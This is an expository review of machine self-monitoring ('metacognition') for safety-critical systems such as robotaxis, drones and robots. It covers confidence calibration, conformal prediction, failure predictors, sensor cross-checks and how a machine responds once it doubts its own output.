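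Their answer is a machine with some degree of self-awareness, by which they mean five abilities:

- Self-monitoring tracks how conditions are affecting the machine and how well it is meeting its goals.
- Self-modelling keeps an up-to-date description of its components and their limits.
- Learning improves its estimates of how well each component performs in different conditions.
- Self-analysis diagnoses problems and plans a response.
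- Self-reporting gives people and other machines the results.

A machine may have only some of these. A Mars rover with all five could work out which observations were still worth making with a partly broken chemical camera, then report to Earth what it had done. For an insulin pump, Bellman and colleagues suggest only a simple layer that recognises unusual patterns and alerts a person. They don't claim that pumps need this now, but they see reasons to put any monitor on board, since a remote monitoring centre would require more communication and give attackers another way in.

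Self-awareness also makes a machine harder to certify. An inspector can check a fixed design against a fixed list of requirements, but a machine that keeps revising its model of itself may behave differently after the inspection. Bellman and colleagues suggest isolating the critical tasks from the adaptive ones, so that the critical tasks keep the guarantees of a conventional design. This reduces the risk but also limits how much self-awareness can help with the critical tasks. Most machines will also contain older components that report nothing about themselves, which the self-aware parts will have to allow for. The article is a research agenda and doesn't test whether a self-aware machine is safer.

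### Johnson's proposal

Johnson proposed metacognition as a specific safety measure, part of a set of four strategies for AI safety. Her research is mainly about software that helps naval crews decide how to defend a ship, but her proposal also covers cyber-physical systems.

Inherently safe design reduces the effect of uncertainty in the training data, for example by using models that their designers can understand and by removing variables that don't cause the outcome. Safety reserves are like the extra strength in a bridge. For AI, they consist of extra checks on the training data and enough time to train and validate the model. Safe fail means that the system stays safe when it fails at its task. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the design, such as audits, operator training and posted warnings.

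Johnson puts metacognition under safe fail, together with manual overrides and explanations operators can follow. The system should recognise uncertain predictions or possible failures, then "alert operators and revert to a manual operation mode". Her definition of metacognition also mentions "self-healing and self-management", which implies that the machine should deal with some problems itself.

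Johnson lists fourteen metacognitive capabilities. They overlap a good deal, and they fit into four groups according to what the machine assesses.

| What the machine assesses | Johnson's capabilities | Example for a drone that inspects bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state | Uncertainty in its knowledge; uncertainty in its outputs; failures of individual components | The recogniser gives "cable" and "branch" almost equal scores |
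| Its situation | Anomalies; unfamiliar situations; complexity of the situation; complexity, uncertainty and unfamiliarity of the context | Snow covers a bridge, but all the training pictures show summer |
| What may go wrong next | Its own failures; poor performance; high-risk courses of action; undesirable emergent behaviour | The planned route passes close to a wire while the wind is rising |
| Its past | A metacognitive memory; past risks, failures and errors; "constructionist learning" with a "self-sufficient locus of control" | Position estimates near this bridge were wrong on earlier flights |

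Some of these capabilities are much harder to build than others. Engineers have long known how to detect a failed component. Emergent behaviour is much harder to detect because it arises from interactions that nobody designed, and it is difficult to monitor for something nobody can describe in advance. The meaning of the constructionist learning item is unclear. In psychology, locus of control is how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them, but Johnson's talk does not define the machine equivalent.

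Nearly all fourteen are forms of monitoring or memory. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the list covers the upward flow in detail but has little on the downward flow. It gives no algorithms and no thresholds for how much uncertainty should trigger an alert. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that all four strategies needed further study and that engineers would have to tailor them to each application.

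### An alert with nobody to receive it

In Johnson's diagrams of both remote-controlled and autonomous systems, sensors feed a model of the environment, which the computer uses to work out what to do. Metacognitive processes run alongside, with their own model and memory. The remote-controlled system gives recommendations and predicted outcomes to an operator, while the autonomous system sends courses of action straight to the machine.

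In a remote-controlled system, a self-monitor can attach a warning to a recommendation. For example, a pilot might see a suggested descent with a note that the altitude estimate is unreliable, and decide to climb instead. In an autonomous system, nobody is there to weigh the warning, so the self-monitor has to change the machine's action directly.

Johnson's fallback of alerting operators and reverting to manual mode requires an operator, and the autonomous diagram has none. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, write about generative AI, but two of their points apply here. They count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for evaluation or control. They also argue that the value of a warning depends on the interface, the workflow and who is accountable for responding. An alert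 in an empty robotaxi, with no connection to the brakes or to a remote assistant, would not count as metacognitive and would be useless as a warning.

Designers can fill the gap by putting a person on call, but the system then depends again on a communication link, and on someone who may need many seconds to understand the scene. In their study of weapons decisions, Johnson and colleagues write that operators can weigh the options if time is available, but that the decision may have to be more automated if time is very short. Reverting to manual mode therefore suits slow problems, such as a robotaxi stopped in front of unfamiliar roadworks. For fast problems, self-management has to mean a specific safe response that the machine can carry out itself, such as braking or holding position.

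In the remote-controlled diagram, by contrast, an operator is present, but a pilot who flies a drone by camera may get no recommendations from the machine, so there is little machine reasoning to monitor. The machine could monitor the pilot instead. A poster by Johnson and colleagues includes systems that identify an operator's errors, inattention, fatigue or misuse. Such monitoring could be useful, as with the cameras Uber installed after the Tempe crash, but it is metacognition only if the operator and the machine count as a single system.

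### Four things it resembles

Fault detection checks whether a component is working as designed. If a drone is turning but its gyroscope keeps sending the same reading, a simple test can detect the failure without examining the drone's reasoning. Metacognition is most needed when every component works but the system still reaches the wrong conclusion, as in the Cruise collision. The two overlap, though, because Johnson's list includes component failures.

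Redundancy means having more than one of something. An airliner has several airspeed sensors so that a single blocked one doesn't leave the pilots without a reading. But two copies of the same image recogniser make the same mistakes, so the second adds nothing. Two different recognisers may disagree, and if the machine then treats both as less reliable, it is using their disagreement as evidence for metacognition.

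An outside safety monitor checks the controller's commands rather than how the controller chose them. This independence is a strength because a geofence, for example, can stop a drone from flying over an airport even when the drone's software has classified the route as clear with high confidence. But the geofence can't prevent a bad decision inside the permitted area, such as landing on a roof that the software has misclassified as a car park.

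Machine metacognition also doesn't require consciousness. Ji and colleagues define metacognition as a functional capacity and exclude conscious introspection and subjective awareness. For example, a phone that requires a passcode because its face recognition found only a weak match is acting on uncertainty, but we don't need to assume that it feels unsure. When engineers say that a machine "doubts" itself, they mean that a score has crossed a threshold.

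Self-monitoring can also use evidence about the machine's task or surroundings. A student may skip an exam question because they sense that they don't know the answer, or because the question is obviously long and difficult. Similarly, a car may slow down because its recogniser's scores have dropped, or because its rain sensor is wet. Johnson's list includes both kinds of evidence, and external evidence may remain reliable when the scores are misleading.

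### The argument in steps

Johnson doesn't set out the case for metacognitive oversight as a formal argument, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Learned components will make some errors in use that designers and testers did not find beforehand.
2. Human operators will miss many of these errors or respond too late.
3. Many of the errors leave signs that the machine can measure before they cause harm.
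4. A self-monitor can recognise enough of these signs in time, without too many false alarms, which are correct decisions that it flags as doubtful.
5. Once the monitor has flagged a likely error, the machine or a person can do something safer than carry on.
6. The harm that this prevents outweighs the harm and expense that the monitor adds.
7. A machine that can seriously injure people should have any safeguard whose benefits outweigh its costs in this way.

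Therefore, such machines should have self-monitors that act on signs of error, as a supplement to human oversight.

The first six premises are empirical, and the last is a value judgement that few people would reject. The Tempe and Cruise collisions and the research on vigilance and takeover times strongly support the claims that undiscovered errors will occur and that operators will miss many of them. These claims show that a safeguard is missing, but not that metacognition can provide it.

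It is less certain that errors leave usable signs. The Cruise car's camera images and tracking record contained some. But software that has never learned to represent a construction worker in yellow may confidently classify the scene as an empty road, and there may be no sign of trouble to monitor.

The premises about signs, recognition and response also have to hold for the same errors. Suppose that 70% of dangerous errors produce signs in time, that the monitor recognises 70% of those, and that the response prevents harm in 70% of the cases it recognises. The monitor then prevents harm from about 34% of dangerous errors. That would be worth having in a car, but the other 66% would need another safeguard. The net benefit would be smaller if false alarms caused rear-end collisions, or if operators relaxed because they trusted the monitor.

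### How others have restated the case

In *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI*, Walker, Haase and colleagues (2025) claim more for metacognition than Johnson does. They argue that it would make AI more robust, easier to interpret, easier to control and better aligned with ethical standards. One example is a car that detects that fog has degraded its camera images and requests data from other sensors.

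They also propose giving the machine a "mood", a number that rises after successes and falls after failures. It feeds into a confidence factor, M:

M = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(E − β + γm)))

E measures how consistent past performance has been, m is the mood, and α, β and γ are adjustable constants. A high M is supposed to make the machine bolder and a low M more cautious. The machine picks the strategy with the highest utility × M.

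As written, this rule can't make the machine more cautious, because it multiplies every strategy's utility by the same M. If overtaking has a utility of 10 and waiting has 8, overtaking scores higher whether M is 0.9 (9 to 7.2) or 0.3 (3 to 2.4). The paper's proof of stability shows only that M stays between 0 and 1, which is true of any function with this shape. The idea is also risky for a car. A good mood based on Cruise's earlier record with pedestrians would not have helped on the night of the collision. Walker and colleagues report no experiments and leave empirical validation to future work.

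*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) connects metacognition to wisdom. Its first author is the psychologist Samuel Johnson, not Bonnie Johnson, whose work it cites on safety. The article describes metacognition as a way to seek missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and check whether the result is plausible. It argues that a machine with accurate confidence and a good model of itself could be safer because it could anticipate its failures and recognise high-risk moments. This is an opinion article that mostly discusses language models. Its engineering suggestions are openly speculative, and it leaves open what metacognition in robots would require. It also predicts that AI will remain a collaborative tool in the medium term rather than act autonomously, although robotaxis already do.

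Chuprov and colleagues go further and argue that metacognition should be a general design principle for AI. One of the three objections they answer is that cheaper computing will make it pointless to use computing carefully. They reply that reasoning about uncertainty should improve robustness at any scale. Another objection is that a system can generate several answers and check them afterwards. They respond that this takes a lot of computing and is often too slow for safety-critical work in real time, which is plainly right for a car that has to brake within a second.

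The remaining objection is that AI already has such monitoring under other names. Chuprov and colleagues partly agree, but they want a common theory to replace the separate solutions to each problem. Such a theory might help researchers, but a car maker with a good test for unfamiliar scenes gains little by calling it metacognition. The case study by Chuprov and colleagues covers federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and a central server decides which of their updates to accept. It involves no moving machinery, and rejecting a suspicious update is far less risky than stopping a car on a motorway.

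Control, or choosing what to do about an error, is the least developed part of machine metacognition. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation on how people acquire these skills, concludes that artificial systems can't yet reliably tell which metacognitive strategy suits a situation or when to use it. Shakarian's survey for the AI conference AAAI finds that researchers have made the most progress on detecting errors and done very little on control.

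Even accurate error detection may not improve the result, because a monitor may establish that an object is not a bus without identifying what it is. A crude monitor can still be useful if the response is good. Shakarian describes a system for turning word problems into equations in which only about 49% of the flagged errors were real, yet the system reached 88% accuracy because it passed flagged cases to a more powerful language model. A false alarm in that system uses a little extra computing time, whereas in a moving car it can cause the car to brake hard unnecessarily with another car close behind.

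## How can a machine tell that it is likely to be wrong?

A self-monitor can catch only errors that leave a measurable sign while there is still time to act. Engineers look for such signs in the system's confidence, how far an input is from the training data, the pattern of past failures, contradictions among the outputs, and conflicts between sensors or with the laws of physics. Each method misses some errors that another would catch.

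### Calibrated confidence

Most recognition software attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each answer, so the cheapest self-monitor is a rule that flags low scores. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of all the objects that the software labels with 80% confidence, 80% should have the right label, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

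Raw confidence scores from neural networks often don't match the networks' actual accuracy, usually because the scores are too high. Engineers can correct them using cases with known answers. For example, if answers scored at 95% turn out to be right only 80% of the time, they can change every 95% to 80%.

A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for identifying errors. Suppose a driving system makes an error in 15% of camera frames. A monitor that gives every frame a confidence of 85% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate the bad frames from the good ones. Researchers often measure how well a monitor separates them with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct case. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC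 of 1.

A machine's confidence scores can be worse than chance at indicating when it is wrong. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) studied software that finds road users in lidar data, and used the software's highest confidence score in each frame to monitor for errors. This gave an AUROC of 0.436 (chance is 0.5), probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of a high score. A more basic problem is that if the software misses a pedestrian completely, it produces no score for that pedestrian, so the monitor has no low score to flag.

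### Noise and ignorance

A confidence of 50% can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the situation or the measurement. For example, a pedestrian and a post 100 metres away may look the same in a blurred picture, and more training won't separate them, though a closer look may. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the system has learned, and more training data can reduce it.

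Cyber-physical systems face uncertainty from both their sensors and their surroundings. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives lens flare in a camera and false radar echoes from manhole covers as examples of imperfect sensing. It also describes open environments where some conditions are unknown to the designers, or even unknowable beforehand.

One way to tell whether a network's uncertainty comes from noisy input or insufficient training data is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. If five networks each give a 50% chance that an object is a pedestrian, the picture is probably ambiguous. If two give 95%, two give 5% and one gives 50%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data was insufficient to determine the answer. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and networks with the same gap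 in their training data may all give the same wrong answer.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns confidence scores into a set of possible answers with a known error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. For example, if a model gives a confidence score to each action a robot could take, and the designers accept an error rate of 10%, the method produces a set of actions that should leave out the right one at most 10% of the time.

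1. The designers collect 99 calibration cases, which are situations with a known right action that played no part in training the model.
2. For each case they compute a score, 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model gave the right action little confidence.
3. They sort the scores and take number (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, counting from the smallest. This 90th smallest score is the threshold. Say that it is 0.70.
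4. In a new case, the robot computes 1 minus the confidence for every action and keeps each action at or below 0.70, which means every action with a confidence of at least 30%.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal bowl 35%, the threshold leaves both as options and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 80% and 12%, the threshold leaves only the plastic bowl and the robot goes ahead.

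If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the method guarantees a probability of at least 90% that the set contains the right action. The new case's score for its right action is unknown, but it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right action is in the set.

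This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. Poor confidence scores make the sets larger, so the robot asks more often, but the right action is in the set just as often.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true rate will usually lie between about 84% and 95%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the promised rate holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

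The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of cases. A rate of 90% could mean 98% by day and 58% at night, if a fifth of the cases are at night. The errors may also be concentrated in the cases where the robot doesn't ask for help. If it acts alone half the time, up to 20% of those actions could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

Above all, new cases must resemble the calibration cases. If the designers calibrate a robot in an office kitchen and then move it to a building site, the 90% figure no longer applies, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

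### The KnowNo experiments

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tested the method in a system called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". Google's language model PaLM 2 generated four possible next steps, and the system added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigned a confidence to each of the five.

KnowNo ran on two kinds of real robot. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, though the model had only partial information about them. A mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

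| Task | System | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Never asks | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asks | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

The planning results came close to the targets, as the theory predicts. Ren and colleagues also found that conformal prediction needed fewer questions than a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined confidence reaches a set total. For the same rate of correct plans, the simpler method asked a question in 81% of the kitchen trials, compared with 67% for KnowNo.

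In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were right. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the movement, and that the person gives the right answer.

KnowNo succeeded in large part because it asked for help often. A robot that needs help in 92% of trials isn't very autonomous, though the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. When they replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, whose confidence was biased towards certain answer letters, the kitchen plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases. A current model would probably need to ask less often, but no model can work out which bowl someone meant if neither the instruction nor the scene contains the answer.

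### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores compare the answers a network can give, so they can be high even when none of those answers fits. A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead checks whether the input resembles the training data.

It usually works on the network's internal features, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on the way from a picture to an answer. Engineers record these features for the training pictures. When a new picture arrives, the detector measures how far its features are from the recorded ones, for example by the average distance to the 50 nearest. Another common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, expresses how far the features are from the training average relative to their normal variation:

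distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new list of features, μ is the average list, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. The detector raises an alarm when the distance is above a chosen threshold, such as one that only 5% of familiar pictures exceed.

This method can detect when a drone trained only on summer pictures encounters a snow-covered bridge. It needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage for a machine that seldom fails. But an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an error, and a familiar one sometimes does. A person in a carnival costume may be easy to detect despite looking unlike anyone in the training pictures, whereas a person half hidden behind a parked van is easy to miss even though the sight is familiar.

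In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used three established detectors of unfamiliar inputs to reject doubtful photographs from a standard set. Their object detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set and between 65.1% and 65.5% of those in the remaining photographs, so the rejections hardly helped.

The problem is worse for robots meant to take on new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) points out that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive, because the robot can handle many of them.

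### Training a second model to predict failures

The alternative, called introspective perception in robotics, is to learn from the system's failures. Engineers run the system on cases with known answers and mark each result as a success or a failure. They then train a second, usually much smaller model to predict the mark. In use, the second model gives each new case a failure score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to *LFA* (2026), which applies the method to object detectors in cars, the second model can take its input from any stage of detection, including the raw image, the internal features and the final output.

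Zimmermann and colleagues trained a model of this kind to predict when their detector would miss someone. The model compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model, and a mismatch counts as a sign of failure. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that passed this check, compared with 65% when the check instead rejected unfamiliar photographs.

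The advantage nearly disappeared when the pictures changed. On six collections that ranged from cartoons and tattoos to photographs of bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in the pictures that the failure predictor passed, compared with 32.8% in those passed by one of the detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The paper's own figures don't support its description of the margins on these collections as large. A failure predictor learns the kinds of failure in its training data, and other kinds may look quite different.

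A monitor that learns from failures also needs many of them, and a good system produces few. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, look for failures in a simulator. Their search program generates a batch of simulated drives, picks out the most informative ones and generates the next batch around them, to gather examples near the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour. A classifier then learns where the boundary lies and can monitor the vehicle in operation. This is one way to build the monitoring that Johnson's list leaves unspecified, but the classifier can only be as good as the simulator.

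Many of these models read the network's internal features, on the theory that the features contain signs of trouble that don't appear in the output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested that theory on two driving systems, one that maps the lanes around the car and one that plans the car's path.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC for lane-map errors | AUROC for path errors |
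|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (for paths, also the car's motion and its driving command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |

Adding the internal features to the outputs brought no clear improvement in either system. Advani and colleagues defined a path error from the planned path itself, which the monitor could read, so the path result might seem circular. They repeated the test with errors that depend on things the monitor couldn't read, such as the position of the road edge, and again found no clear improvement. If this holds for other systems, a regulator or an outside company could build a competent monitor without access to the internals of a car maker's network.

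### Rules that flag contradictions

A machine can detect some of its errors without a confidence score by checking whether its outputs contradict each other or common knowledge. If it labels an object as a bus but not as a vehicle, at least one of those decisions is wrong.

People can write such rules by hand, but a program can also learn them, as the conference keynote *Artificial Metacognition* describes (Shakarian, 2026). The program tests many candidate conditions, such as "the label is bus, and a second model gives a different label". For each one, it checks how often the condition holds in the training data and how often the label is wrong when it does. It keeps the conditions that are both common and strongly linked to errors.

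A condition is useful only if rejecting the labels that meet it makes the remaining labels more accurate. This happens exactly when the rejected labels have a higher error rate than all labels of that class.

Suppose that software labels 1,000 objects as buses and is right about 900, an error rate of 10%. A rule flags the 60 "buses" that are less than 1.5 metres wide, and 30 of them turn out not to be buses. Because this 50% error rate is higher than the overall 10%, rejecting all 60 labels raises the accuracy from 90% to 92.6% (870 of the remaining 940). If only 3 of the 60 had been wrong, an error rate of 5%, rejecting all 60 would have lowered the accuracy to 89.7%.

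Even the good rule makes the software reject 30 real buses. Relabelling the flagged objects may not help. If the 60 consist of 30 buses, 18 vans and 12 lorries, calling them all vans makes 42 errors, compared with 30 if they are left as buses. Shakarian's general argument is that a well-trained model has already chosen the most probable label, and although a flagged label is less reliable than usual, the next most probable one is often worse.

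Rules can also help combine several models in a new environment. In one system that Shakarian presents, each model has its own error-detecting rules from training. The system accepts as many of the models' labels as possible while keeping contradictions few. In tests on aerial images from unfamiliar conditions, this was consistently the best of the approaches compared.

Rules fail when the outputs are wrong but consistent. If the software never detects a pedestrian, its output may show an empty road, which breaks no rule about labels. A rule about changes over time could catch some of these errors. For example, a rule that a pedestrian who was just hit does not vanish would have flagged the Cruise car's tracking record, although somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand or find it in data from similar crashes.

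### Cross-checks between sensors and against physics

Sensors that measure the same thing in different ways rarely fail in the same way. Lens flare doesn't affect radar, and a manhole cover that causes a false radar echo is still recognizable in a camera image. A cross-check uses one sensor to predict what another should measure, and raises an alarm if the actual measurement differs from the prediction by more than the sensors' normal noise can explain.

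For example, a drone's air-pressure sensor puts it 50 metres above its take-off point, with a typical error of 1 metre. Its downward laser measures 42 metres to the ground, with a typical error of half a metre. If the errors are independent, the two readings should typically differ by about √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.1 metres. They differ by 8 metres, more than seven times as much, which is almost certainly not noise. Either sensor could be wrong, or both could be right if the drone is above an 8-metre building. A third source, such as a map or a camera, could show which explanation is correct.

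A machine can also check whether its sensor readings are physically possible. If the position from a drone's satellite receiver jumps 30 metres in a tenth of a second, the drone would have to be flying at 300 metres per second, so the position must be wrong. The wheel-speed monitor that ended the Cruise dragging made this kind of check.

Some physical relationships are hard to write down, but a computer can learn them. Litton and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded measurements from a water-treatment testbed in normal operation and again after planting faults in its software. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Learning the relationships accurately took more than 500 faulty versions of the software.

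A robot can also compare its successive plans. Many robots plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the plans overlap. If the overlapping parts differ greatly, the robot may be behaving erratically. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this check with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and needs no examples of failure for either. Comparing plans can't catch a robot that consistently reaches for the wrong object.

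Cross-checks add hardware costs, and Yatbaz and colleagues note that sensors used only for monitoring aren't always worth their price in a production car. Cross-checks also fail when one condition causes the same error in both sources, such as fog that obscures the view of both the camera and the lidar.

### Recent results on the road

Yatbaz and colleagues ran an unusually complete test of a failure predictor for driving. They applied a widely used lidar detector to nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors.

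The monitor reads a summary of the detector's internal features over four successive frames spanning 1.5 seconds. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor with a single frame and 0.617 for a measure of distance from familiar frames.

| Errors caught | False alarms, as a share of correct frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At two frames per second, a monitor set to catch 80% of the errors would raise about one false alarm every second, and no car could brake for all of them. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a low-overhead extra signal rather than a safeguard in its own right, which is right at these rates.

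Versions of the monitor trained to predict future errors had an AUROC of 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.668 for errors 2.5 seconds ahead, so performance declines slowly with time. These scores overstate how well the monitor predicts new errors, because some errors last for several frames. If it recognises that the detector is missing a pedestrian now, it will often be right about the next half second too.

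Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, found a similar problem in predicting when drivers will take control back from a driver-assistance system. Their benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours of everyday driving. Models could recognise the start of a takeover, mainly from the driver's movements of the wheel and pedals. When the researchers withheld those signals and cut off the data before the takeover began, every model did little better than one that gives the same probability each time. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to errors, such as a change of route. Even so, a failure predictor can seem to give early warning when it is reacting to something that has already begun.

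### Recent results with robots

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They are a hard test for self-monitoring because people expect them to handle tasks outside their training. According to *SAFE*, they succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but in only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

*SAFE* compares several kinds of monitor on such models. On new tasks in simulation, average AUROC was 0.54 to 0.62 for measures of the robot model's own confidence, 0.58 to 0.74 for measures of distance from recorded runs, and 0.77 to 0.78 for a small model trained to predict failure. This small model adds less than a millisecond per step, but some consistency checks make the robot's model 1.5 to 2.2 times slower because they need ten alternative plans at every step.

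*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by a form of conformal prediction that uses only successful runs. The threshold varies during a run because scores change even when all goes well. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold in the same way. This method limits false alarms to a chosen rate but does not limit missed detections, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained their monitor only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn what leads to a failure rather than what follows one. They count an alarm as a detection only if it comes by the time of the failure, which a Gemini model marked in the video. Their joint threshold limits both false alarms and missed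 detections. If the calibration data can't support both limits, the method gives no threshold.

They compared it with a standard conformal threshold for the same monitor, with a false-alarm limit of 20%:

| Threshold | Tasks | False alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | Familiar | 19% | 73% |
| Standard conformal | New | 37% | 62% |
| Joint | Familiar | 10% | 58% |
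| Joint | New | 16% | 37% |

On familiar tasks, the standard threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the limit on average. On new tasks, which did not resemble the calibration cases, the rate was nearly twice the limit. The joint threshold stayed within the limit on average, but it missed almost two thirds of the failures on new tasks and was available in only 7 of the 14 test runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead addresses the same problem by changing the data on which engineers train and calibrate the monitor.

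These results come from simulation. Podolinsky and colleagues also tested their monitor on a real arm, with 399 attempts at eight tasks such as putting a toy mushroom on a plate. It caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks but only 26% on a new one, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The monitor from *SAFE* caught 25% on a new task, and random alarms would have caught about 20%. The standard for "in time" is generous, since it includes alarms at the moment of failure, when the robot can do little to prevent it.

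### The five methods compared

Conformal prediction isn't a sixth method in this comparison, because it can set the alarm threshold for several of the others.

| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Close calls between known options | Confident errors and objects with no score | Very low, plus cases with known answers | With conformal prediction, a limit on the error rate for cases like the calibration cases |
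| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Errors on inputs unlike the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs | Usually low, with no need for examples of failure | With conformal prediction, a limit on false alarms for familiar inputs |
| Introspective perception | Failures similar to recorded ones | New kinds of failure | Many recorded failures, but little computing in use | With enough recorded failures, limits on both false alarms and missed detections for similar cases |
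| Error-detecting rules | Contradictory outputs | Errors that are consistent with everything else | Expert time or labelled data | An alarm whenever the condition holds, but no limit on missed detections |
| Cross-checks | Sensor faults and impossible movements | Errors that mislead both sources alike | Sometimes extra sensors | A limit on false alarms if the normal noise is well known |

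## What should a machine do once it doubts itself?

Once its self-monitor raises an alarm, a machine can continue more cautiously, switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, go to a minimal risk condition, or ask or alert a person. The right choice depends mainly on how much time is left and how serious the consequences of a false alarm would be.

### Four responses

| Response | When it suits | Example | Main weakness |
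|---|---|---|---|
| Continue more cautiously | The doubt is mild and danger isn't imminent | A car slows down and leaves a longer gap in fog | The machine still relies on the component it doubts |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Danger is close and has a known remedy | A fighter jet pulls up before it hits the ground | It covers only dangers that the designers specified |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The doubt won't clear soon and there is somewhere safe to stop | A car parks on the shoulder | Stopping can create a new danger |
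| Ask or alert a person | The question needs judgement and can wait | A robotaxi asks how to get round roadworks | The answer may be late or wrong |

The least disruptive response is usually for the machine to act more cautiously. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives its sensors more time to get a clear view. Fraunhofer IKS's *Adaptive safety and performance management* describes research on machines that assess the risk of their current situation and adjust to it, so that designers needn't always assume the worst case.

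Frequent false alarms can make even a mild response impractical. The lidar monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues could produce about one false alarm a second, and a car that slowed down for each would hardly ever get back up to speed.

### The time budget

Asking a person is safe only if there is time for the whole exchange:

time to harm > detection + communication + human response + manoeuvre

Detection time runs from the start of the problem to the alarm. Communication time includes sending the alarm to the person and the command back. Human response time includes any wait for a free operator and the time to understand the scene and decide. Designers should allow for slow responses, since the slowest drivers in takeover studies need several times as long as the typical driver.

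Suppose a drone inspecting a bridge can't tell whether a dark line ahead is a cable or a shadow, so it stops and hovers. Its battery will last another 480 seconds. Detection takes 1 second, communication 1 second, the operator's response 90 seconds, and flying home and landing 180 seconds. That adds up to 272 seconds, so the drone has time to ask the operator. If it has no answer after 300 seconds, it has to leave anyway. Hovering gives it this time. If it had kept flying towards the line at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, it would have had two seconds.

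*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where only an automatic response would do. On a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet radioed the student to recover when the F-16 was at about 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000. At the F-16's average rate of fall, about four seconds passed between the first call and the last.

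Detection and communication worked, but nobody who could hear the calls could move the controls. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

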